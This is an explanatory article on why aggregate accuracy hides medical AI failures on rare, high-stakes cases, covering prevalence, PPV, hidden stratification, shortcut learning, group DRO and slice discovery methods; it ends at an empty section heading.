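# Evaluating AI reliability on rare, high-stakes cases

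## How a high average score can hide a dangerous failure

The headline score for an AI system that reads X-rays, sorts patients by urgency or suggests diagnoses is usually its aggregate accuracy, the share of all test cases it gets right, with every case counted equally. This score is a good guide to how often the system errs but a poor guide to which cases it gets wrong. In medicine, a few mistakes can do most of the damage, so which cases a system gets wrong can matter more than how many. Evaluating reliability on rare, high-stakes cases means measuring the errors on those cases directly.

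Suppose 10,000 patients come in with the same complaint, and 100 of them have a dangerous condition. Two systems classify each case as dangerous or harmless. System A is right on 99% of the harmless cases and 40% of the dangerous ones. System B is right on 96% of the harmless cases and 95% of the dangerous ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases cleared (of 9,900) | 9,801 | 9,504 |
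| False alarms | 99 | 396 |
| Dangerous cases caught (of 100) | 40 | 95 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 60 | 5 |
| Aggregate accuracy | 98.4% | 96.0% |

A has the better score but misses 60 dangerous cases, while B misses 5. A third system that called every case harmless without looking at any would score 99.0% and beat both. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a real model on accuracy by putting everyone in the low-risk group.

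B catches more cases but also raises 297 more false alarms. Whether that makes it better depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

### Why the rare group barely moves the average

Divide the cases into subgroups. Let $p_g$ be the share of all cases that belong to subgroup $g$, and $a_g$ the system's accuracy within that subgroup. Then

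$$\text{aggregate accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g .$$

For system A this gives $0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.9841$. The dangerous cases contribute 0.004 to the total, and they would contribute 0.01 if A caught every one. Missing all the dangerous cases therefore lowers the average by only one percentage point compared with catching them all. A developer could raise the average by the same amount by improving accuracy on the harmless cases by just over one point. For a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000, the difference between missing every case and catching every case shrinks to 0.05 points, which can disappear when the score is rounded to one decimal place.

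When the two subgroups are people with and without a condition, medical statistics has names for the terms. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the condition (1% in the example). Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects: 40% for A, 95% for B. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly clears: 99% for A, 96% for B. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write the weighted sum as

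$$\text{accuracy} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{specificity} \times (1 - \text{prevalence}).$$

The exercise electrocardiogram, used as a test for coronary disease, has a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. In a group where 90% of patients have the disease, the test is right about 63% of the time. In a group where 5% have it, the test is right about 89% of the time. The test misses four in ten sick patients in both groups, but it is right more often in the second because there are fewer sick patients to miss.

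One fix is to drop the prevalence weights and take the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, called balanced accuracy. This gives A 69.5% and B 95.5%, which makes A's problem visible. But equal weights are also a choice, and Van Calster and colleagues object to the closely related Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) because medicine almost never values the two equally.

The mix of cases in a test set can shift a real AI system's score just as much. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a model that uses what a doctor learns at a patient's first visit to estimate whether the patient has a rare disease. On 31,505 cases, its accuracy was 89.2%, with a specificity of 93.5% and a sensitivity of 77.8%, so it missed more than one in five rare cases. Rare diseases make up about 27% of the cases in their dataset, so ruling out rare disease in every patient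 would score only about 73%. In a clinic where rare disease made up 5% of cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 92.7%. The model would still miss more than one in five rare cases, and ruling out rare disease in every patient would be more accurate, at 95%.

### Why most alarms for a rare disease are false

Sensitivity starts from the patient's true condition, which nobody knows when the test result comes in. A doctor looking at an alarm needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. Bayes' theorem gives it:

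$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}.$$

If a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 200,000 people for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, 100 of them will have the disease and the test will find 99. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 199,900, or 1,999 people. About 95% of its 2,098 alarms will therefore be false, even though it classifies 99% of the people correctly.

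PPV therefore depends on both the test and the population. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of prenatal screening for chromosomal abnormalities, which affect about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42. The same test has a PPV of 2% in young mothers and 34% in a higher-risk group.

Most of a test's alarms can be correct even when the condition is rare. Congenital hypothyroidism, a thyroid deficiency present from birth, affects about 1 child in 2,000 in the United Kingdom and can cause severe intellectual disability if treated late. In *Newborn Screening for Primary Congenital Hypothyroidism*, Knowles, Oerton and colleagues (2018) followed a year of the national screening programme, covering 813,087 babies. The programme found 418 affected children, missed 14 and raised 207 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 96.8%, slightly below that of the imaginary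 test above, but two in three of its alarms were correct because its specificity was 99.97%. About 3 healthy babies in 10,000 got a false alarm, compared with 1 in 100 in the imaginary test.

Even here, accuracy is a nearly useless measure of what the programme achieved. The programme was 99.97% accurate, but testing nobody and declaring every baby healthy would have been 99.95% accurate.

Genomic screening shows the same spread between tests. *Predictive value of genomic screening* estimates a PPV of 3.2% for long QT syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder that affects about 1 person in 2,500, and 87.5% for cystic fibrosis, which is rarer, at 1 in 3,200.

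### Rare, high-stakes, difficult and unfamiliar

Discussions of dangerous AI errors often confuse four properties of a case, each of which can occur without the others. A case is rare if cases like it make up a small share of those the system handles. It is high-stakes if an error can cause severe or irreversible harm. It is difficult if the available information does not clearly distinguish the possible answers, so that a competent human would struggle too. It is unlike the training data if nothing in that data closely resembles it.

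A model can do well on uncommon cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to tell normal X-rays of bones and joints from abnormal ones. Only 11% of the abnormal images showed metal plates or screws, which makes them uncommon, though not rare by the standards of disease, and the model handled them best. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random abnormal image above a random normal one, was 0.98 for images with hardware and 0.91 overall. The training data included such images, and missing a screw that a surgeon put in on purpose seldom hurts anyone.

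An ordinary heart attack is high-stakes, but emergency departments see many, the typical case has a recognisable pattern, and training data contain plenty of examples. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) argue in *The Average Patient Fallacy* that "prevalence is a poor proxy for importance". They contrast heart attacks with giant cell myocarditis, a very rare inflammation of the heart muscle that can cause heart failure so fast that minutes matter. They expect a system tuned to the average heart attack to do well on heart attacks and fail on the myocarditis.

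A case can be difficult without being rare or especially dangerous, as with a child's sore throat. Sore throats are among the most common reasons for taking a child to a doctor, yet, according to *Positive Rate of Tests for Group a Streptococcus and Viral Features*, the signs of streptococcal and viral infection overlap so broadly that doctors usually can't tell them apart by clinical features alone. Most of these infections clear up by themselves, as *The Role of Physical Examination and Clinical Scores in Distinguishing Streptococcal Colonization* points out, so a wrong guess usually does little harm. Degenerative joint disease is a similar case in the bone X-rays. It was the largest abnormal subgroup that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, at 43%, but the model's AUC on it was 0.76, much worse than on hardware.

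The remaining property doesn't require an unusual patient. A hospital might install a new X-ray machine whose routine chest films all differ slightly from those in the training set. A radiologist could read the new films without trouble, but the model may do worse, and automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs may miss the change. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes subtle variations in how a machine acquires an image that degrade performance without triggering such checks. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists site-specific artefacts among the causes of failure in imaging systems that do well on average.

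Machine-learning research makes some of the same distinctions. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) separates atypical examples, which are uncommon but come from the same source as the rest of the data, from examples that come from outside it. For 3D object detection, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) separates rare objects from hard ones, because selecting examples by a model's uncertainty finds both, and they need different remedies. Labelling a further 3% of the remaining data, selected for rarity, brought large gains on the rare objects. For a hard case such as a sore throat, more examples would help much less, because the missing information comes from a throat swab.

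*ClinEdge* (2026) is a set of 32 real patient cases that its makers chose for difficulty. Every AI system they tested failed on the same third of the cases. This result is informative about hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often the systems would err in a normal week, and the makers warn against reading it that way.

In practice, rarity, severity and difference from the training data tend to occur together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite the rough truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, which would mean that the subgroups with the least weight in the average account for a disproportionate share of the harm. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where the labels don't record the subgroup. Azhir and colleagues describe a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of an antibiotic for acne, an exceedingly rare reaction. The hospital's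 early-warning system never issued an alert. Its training cases of lung failure came largely from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, so this patient was unlike the training data.

### Why rare diseases are common

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from rare diseases, a term with a fairly settled meaning. *Enfermedades raras* (2025), the Spanish text of a World Health Assembly resolution, gives the common definition of a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. The United States defines it as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, which was about 1 person in 1,160 when Congress passed the law in 1983.

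According to the resolution, there are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and more than 300 million people live with them. If those people were spread evenly, each disease would affect about 43,000 of the world's some eight billion people. Each disease would be very rare, even though nearly 4% of humanity has one of them. A general practitioner may therefore never see a particular rare disease but will regularly see patients with rare diseases. A correct diagnosis can take more than five years, according to the resolution.

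The real distribution is very uneven. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) adds up the prevalence figures in Orphanet, a European reference database, and estimates that 3.5% to 5.9% of people have a rare disease at any one time. The estimate excludes rare cancers and infections, and usable figures existed for only about two thirds of the remaining diseases, so the true share is probably higher. Of the diseases analysed, 84.5% each affect fewer than one person in a million, while 149 diseases account for roughly 80% of the patients.

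An average taken only over patients with rare diseases can therefore hide failures too. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* applied the same method to one country and found that 3,135 diseases, 84% of those it included, account for less than 1% of the country's rare-disease patients. A system could fail on all 3,135 and still be right for more than 99% of patients with a rare disease. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of newly described rare diseases at 260 to 280 a year, and a model cannot have learned from records of a disease first described after its training ended.

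A hospital that bought system A because of its 98.4% score would want to know several things the score doesn't show. Why would training produce a system that does so well on common cases and so badly on dangerous ones? What kind of test, with how many dangerous cases, would have exposed the problem before deployment? How heavily should 60 missed cases count against 297 fewer false alarms? Does A report lower confidence on the cases it gets wrong, so that a doctor could take those over?

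## Why models fail on rare cases and unlabelled subgroups

Standard training tends to produce systems like A. A network learns by adjusting its parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce its average loss over the training cases. The loss on a case is a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct one. Split by subgroup, the average is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g p_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

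Here $L_g$ is the average loss within subgroup $g$, and $p_g$ is the subgroup's share of the cases, as in aggregate accuracy. Suppose an adjustment would lower the loss on the harmless 99% of cases by 0.01 and raise the loss on the dangerous 1% by 0.9. The harmless cases would lower the overall average by 0.0099 and the dangerous ones would raise it by 0.009, so training makes the adjustment.

*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the result with four clusters of points, one large and one small in each of two classes. A standard classifier separates the two large clusters with a diagonal line and misclassifies both small ones. A horizontal line would do better on the worst-handled cluster, but training for average performance doesn't produce it.

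Large networks can avoid this trade-off during training and still fail on rare cases. A big enough network can fit every training case, including the rare ones, so its loss is close to zero on all of them. But if it was trained on only a handful of cases of some kind, it may have memorised their details and learned little that applies to new ones. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a network that predicts named attributes of a face, such as hair colour, and then uses them to classify the face as male or female. Blond men without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the data, compared with about 22% for the matching group of women. The network predicted these men's attributes correctly but still got their sex wrong, because the training data had too few examples of that combination.

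Training also rewards shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany the right answer without being a reason for it. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. A network may also learn a shortcut its developers don't expect. Konforti and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, but some of its remaining errors came from size. About 94% of the birds marked as medium-sized were waterbirds, so when the network mistook a landbird for a medium-sized bird, it tended to classify the bird as a waterbird.

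*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows mathematically that even very simple models can rely on a shortcut in tasks that a reliable feature alone would solve, and gives two reasons. The geometric reason is that training favours solutions with small weights, and separating thousands of typical cases by the reliable feature takes larger weights than separating a few exceptions. The model therefore uses the shortcut for the typical cases and just enough of the reliable feature to handle the exceptions. The statistical reason is that the shortcut correlates with the answer, so the first steps of training put weight on it, and later steps remove that weight very slowly. In the simple tasks studied, the failure disappears when the training data has neither this difference in required weights nor this correlation.

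### How often a fact appears in the training text

For a language model, rare cases include facts that few documents mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each trivia question, the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

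The count is rough. The researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, it matters that both names appear together. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the frequency of either name alone no longer predicted accuracy. Presumably the same holds in medicine, so a model could be trained on a lot of text about a disease and still answer questions about one of its unusual signs incorrectly.

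Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about obscure things do not seem to be inherently harder. The researchers also took a sample of questions, deleted every relevant document from a training corpus (about 30% of the text) and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what remained. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had lost many documents. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few documents to lose, because the model trained on the full corpus had rarely answered those correctly anyway. This is good evidence that having more relevant documents in the training text causes a model to answer more accurately.

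Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on rare facts. They give a figure of a quadrillion parameters in the paper's introduction and more than a quintillion, a thousand times as many, in its analysis. Neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast. Both extend a trend line past the largest BLOOM model, to models thousands or millions of times its size, and assume that nothing changes except size.

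Models do better on rare facts when they can look them up. When given the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, models were no less accurate on rare facts than on common ones. An ordinary search tool also raised accuracy at every level of rarity. It helped most on rare facts, even though it was somewhat worse at finding text about them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 points the same way:

- *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, shows how long the tail is. Entities of middling or low frequency make up 99.7% of those in Wikipedia.
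- *TailNLG* (2026) compared well-documented entities, such as London, with obscure ones, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. Language models had higher perplexity on the obscure ones, which means they found the text harder to predict.
- *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance falls non-linearly as facts get rarer, and that the gains from larger models and more data go mostly to frequent facts.
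- *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text alone, so its experiments added synthetic data to the natural text. Models that small say little about today's largest ones.

According to *RPDR* (2026), language models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model that did this with diseases would fluently describe a common disease that resembles the rare one, which is harder to notice than an answer of "I don't know". Tests of rare-disease diagnosis could measure how often this happens.

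### Changing what training optimises

The simplest remedy is to give rare classes more weight in the average. With $K$ classes, of which class $y$ makes up a share $\pi_y$ of the training data, class reweighting minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_y = \frac{1}{K\pi_y},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single case. In the example of systems A and B, each dangerous case gets a weight of 50 and each harmless one a weight of about 0.5, so the two classes count equally.

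With this weighting, one mislabelled dangerous case distorts training as much as 99 mislabelled harmless ones. The network also estimates probabilities as if half of all patients had the dangerous condition, so someone has to correct them before a doctor can rely on them. If a large network already fits every training case, its losses are close to zero, so weighting them may change little.

Logit adjustment corrects the scores instead. A logit, $f_y(x)$, is the raw score a network gives to class $y$ before it converts its scores to probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class given the evidence is proportional to $\pi_y$ times the probability of the evidence given the class. Subtracting $\log \pi_y$ from the logit removes the first factor, and the classes then compete as if they were equally common. The system picks

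$$\arg\max_y \,\big[f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y\big],$$

where $\tau = 1$ gives the full correction and $\tau = 0$ none. Suppose an unadjusted network gives a patient a 5% chance of having the dangerous condition and therefore answers "harmless". Full adjustment multiplies the odds by 99, which turns 5% into 84%, and the system raises an alarm.

Developers can also build the correction into training, with the loss

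$$\log\Big[1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \Big(\frac{\pi_{y'}}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{f_{y'}(x) - f_y(x)}\Big].$$

When $y$ is rare, the ratio $\pi_{y'}/\pi_y$ is large, so the network must score the correct class well above the others to lower the loss.

With two classes, adjusting the scores after training only moves the threshold for an alarm. System A would catch more dangerous cases and raise more false alarms. A dangerous case that A scored below most of the harmless ones would stay below them, because the adjustment doesn't change which features the network has learned.

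Both methods work on classes. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, can protect any subgroup that someone has defined, such as landbirds on water. It replaces the average with the worst group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The usual algorithm gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$. After each step, it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The next step reduces the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, so training keeps shifting toward whichever group has the highest loss.

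Group DRO needs to know which group each training case belongs to. Sohoni and colleagues tried to do without those labels. They trained a network normally, clustered the cases by the network's internal features and ran group DRO with the clusters as groups. For the face data, they clustered the features of a separate, pretrained network instead. The table gives performance on the worst or most relevant subgroup, as accuracy for the first three rows and AUC × 100 for the skin lesions.

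| Test data | Standard training | Group DRO on clusters | Group DRO on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.7 | 83.3 | 90.7 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 40.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 94.2 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| Skin lesions without a coloured patch | 92.2 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

The gains are large on birds and faces, two standard tests for this kind of failure in which researchers already knew the misleading feature. On skin lesions, the only medical data in the comparison, group DRO made almost no difference, even with human labels. A method that shifts training toward the worst group helps only if the extra training emphasis can improve the network's performance on that group. Lesions that needed a biopsy for diagnosis may not show enough on the surface for the network to classify them.

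*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that when a group is very small, its few examples often fail to show its full range, which hurts group DRO and similar methods. Having so few examples also makes it hard to choose between versions of a model. If the validation data contain two minority cases, a long search can find a model that gets both right by chance. In one of the study's face experiments, the setting that did best on the validation data did not do best on the test data.

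Group DRO also does not account for harm. It prioritises the group with the highest loss, whether the cases in that group are deadly or trivial, even if worst-group performance is the wrong target.

### Subgroups nobody labelled

A medical label usually covers several conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. If a system fails on one kind and the labels don't distinguish it from the others, the remedies above can't be applied and the test score doesn't reveal the failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such failures.

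In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses that matter in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. One study did this for a network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. The network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which break the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the roughly 12 that the network missed. With only 38 subtle fractures, a confidence interval around the 90.0% would be wide.

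Schema completion finds only the subgroups the expert thought to list. Listing every subgroup is expensive or impossible, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date.

Error auditing starts from a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) it had missed showed no chest drain. A drain is a tube that lets the trapped air out, so doctors have usually already diagnosed and treated a patient who has one. A collapsed lung is usually benign once treated but can kill if it is not.

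The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. Classifying every film with a drain as a collapsed lung would find those 80% without using any information about the lungs themselves. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

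AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A network gives each film a score, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of cases caught against the share of people without the condition who are wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. As with the bone X-rays, the AUC equals the chance that the network ranks a random film with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. An untreated collapsed lung therefore scored below a random film without the condition about 23% of the time, compared with about 6% for a treated one.

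Because AUC compares pairs of films, it doesn't depend on how common the condition is, which makes it look like a cure for the problems of accuracy. But it still averages over the cases that have the condition. If every subgroup faces the same comparison films, then

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_s r_s\, \text{AUC}_s,$$

where $r_s$ is subgroup $s$'s share of the cases with the condition. A large, easy subgroup can hide a small, hard one here too. (The published figures don't quite fit the formula. Weights of 80% and 20% give 0.91, not 0.87, so the calculations presumably used different sets of films.)

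An audit depends on someone noticing a pattern in the model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry most about very rare subgroups that the model handles very badly, because an auditor may see only one or two of these errors and find no pattern.

In the remaining method, an algorithm groups the films before a reviewer examines them. The team took the network's internal features for all test films with a given label, grouped similar films by k-means clustering, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. This worked for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one, a difference a reviewer would almost certainly notice. The method failed on MURA, the set of bone and joint X-rays. The high-error and low-error clusters had similar shares of films with metal hardware (29% and 26%) and degenerative joint disease (12%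 and 8%), even though the network did far better on hardware than on joint disease.

Clustering can separate cases only if the network's features distinguish them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that those features often suppress the irregularities that cause a failure. When that happens, clustering misses the irregularities because the features no longer contain them.

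The poor result on joint disease was also partly due to inconsistent labelling. The original labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports. They regard this failure as clinically unimportant, which illustrates why finding a weak subgroup is useful only if someone then assesses how much its errors matter.

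### Whether the drain was to blame

A low AUC on films without drains could mean that the network was looking at drains, but it could also mean that untreated collapsed lungs are smaller and harder to see. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, provide better evidence that networks rely on drains. They trained new networks on CXR14 and on a second public collection, CheXpert, and compared films with and without drains. The networks were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, even in patients whose lungs weren't collapsed. Differences in how visible the disease is can't explain the higher confidence in patients who don't have it.

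The shortcut also explained why earlier studies had found that such networks perform differently on men and women, even when the training data contain equal numbers of both. Olesen and colleagues found the same gap on CheXpert, but it was no longer statistically significant once they balanced the test set so that men and women had drains at the same rate.

Their automatic search then found a shortcut that nobody had reported. To detect atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, the networks seemed to rely on heart monitor cables. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the films sampled from the group on which the networks performed worst and 10% of those from the group on which they performed best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. The exact percentages are uncertain because non-experts labelled the cables, using 100 films per group.

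Olesen and colleagues also cast doubt on the well-known figure from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that 80% of collapsed-lung cases have drains. In their CXR14 labels, drains appear in only 49.5% of the men with a collapsed lung and 42.8% of the women. Their labels came partly from non-experts and left out films on which labellers disagreed. The shortcut exists whichever figure is closer, but how much treated cases dominate the average is less certain.

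More detailed labels may prevent the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (*BMJ Open*, 2021). On 2,557 X-ray examinations, its AUC for a simple collapsed lung was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, a form that pushes the centre of the chest to one side, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998. The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and they ruled out a drop that large in every subgroup they tested.

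The lowest figure for a simple collapsed lung was 0.968, for patients lying down or half upright, the only subgroup that the 124 labels didn't cover. The researchers take this as circumstantial evidence that labelling helps, but add that a collapsed lung is harder to see in those positions anyway.

Annalise.ai, the system's developer, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interests. The test films came from the same population as the training films, and only 65 patients without a drain had a simple collapsed lung. The team didn't train a second network without the extra labels, so the study can't show that the labels made the difference. It is still good evidence that the drain failure is avoidable, but it can't rule out poor performance on subgroups that nobody on the team thought to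 check.

### When the best model on average does worst

A hospital choosing between models will usually pick the one with the best average score, assuming it will also do best on the hospital's own patients. Studies have tended to support this assumption, finding that models that score higher on data like their training data also score higher on data from elsewhere, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line".

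Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that a model's accuracy on familiar data can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on a large share of new cases. They trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a finding from those without, using data from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of +0.86. The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which this correlation was as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on those images.

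A search through 71,433 images might find an odd subset by luck. The researchers therefore chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, and the result held when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the chosen subset isn't just a collection of hard cases.

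Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range covers several kinds of data, from 6% for a set of drawings to 75% for chest X-rays. The study compared models with one another, so it doesn't show that any model was wrong about 75% of patients. A correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across many models, so a top model could still do fine.

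The subset is also hard to describe. A category of less common pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lung, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. That difference is real but too small for a hospital to act on. Finding the subset took labelled images from the new setting and well over a thousand models, which few hospitals have. In practice, the finding gives hospitals a reason to test a model on local patients, by subgroup, before trusting its rank.

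The reversal didn't appear in general vision-language models used without further training. On the chest X-ray subset, their correlation was +0.94. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the models' training data may have included both sets of images or neither.

### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

Since 2019, researchers have built many successors to the clustering experiment, called slice discovery methods. Most represent each case's content as a list of numbers, cluster the cases, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. A person then looks at the worst clusters and tries to work out what the cases in each one have in common.

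Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak subgroups, so it is hard to measure how well a method finds them. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation. Researchers usually plant a weakness, or use data with a known one, and check whether the method finds it. *Domino* (2022) did this in 1,235 settings, including medical images. Its method found 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the subgroup exactly right in 35% of settings.

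Konforti and colleagues compared newer methods on four image datasets. For their main measure, they took the discovered group that best matched a known weak subgroup and calculated what fraction of its ten most typical images belonged to that subgroup. On ordinary networks, Domino scored between 0.44 and 0.75. This measure is generous. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.53, but only 5% of all the images in the matching groups belonged to the known subgroups.

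The *CB-SLICE* method scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it works only on networks that first predict named attributes, which someone has to supply. In these tests, the supplied list included the attributes that defined the weak subgroups, such as background and hair colour. The method therefore complements schema completion, since it can find which combination of listed attributes causes trouble but can't identify an attribute missing from the list.

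Chest X-rays are a more relevant test. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained classifiers with three kinds of planted failure, then searched for the failures using images, written reports and technical records. The table uses the same top-ten measure. Its first column shows the share of all the classifier's errors that came from the weak subgroup, which is what a reviewer would see without any search.

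| Planted failure | No search | Images only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (tubes and other devices) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Too few training examples (side views) | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Wrong labels (frontal views) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The 0.91 came from the technical records alone, which state the angle of each film, so the answer was already in the data. With wrong labels, the images-only search did no better than reading through the errors. The test sets also made the method's task easier, because 20% of their 300 images belonged to the weak subgroup, or 60 images, compared with three for a subgroup that made up 1%.

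Someone has to interpret each cluster a method produces. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of images that an object-detection model had handled badly, asked them to describe where the model fails, and checked each description on new images. Descriptions were correct more often for groups from a discovery tool than for random samples of errors. But a description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and different people often described the same group differently. A cluster of snowy street scenes can easily lead someone to conclude that the model fails in snow, even if it does well on all the other snowy scenes. The problem may be worse with medical images because discovered groups can lack a clear clinical meaning, as *Beyond Metadata* points out.

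A search through enough subgroups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. Researchers have begun to correct for this. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages results over repeated runs with different random seeds. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) corrects for multiple testing when it checks which patient characteristics are over-represented in a discovered group.

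Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured the downside of such caution. Their procedure takes a list of yes/no properties of test questions and compares a model's error rates with and without each property. It then shuffles the labels at random to see how large a difference chance can produce. To be confirmed, a property that stands out must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points on separate questions. They tested the procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, using 160 questions about linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest, and the procedure easily confirmed the difference. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search method reported weak groups, but the new procedure confirmed none.

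The procedure may have missed real gaps. In simulations with 115 to 160 test cases, it confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The gap between all hip fractures and the subtle ones was 8 points, which is within that range. A gap had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to catch it in about 80% of simulations.

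## How many cases it takes to detect a rare failure

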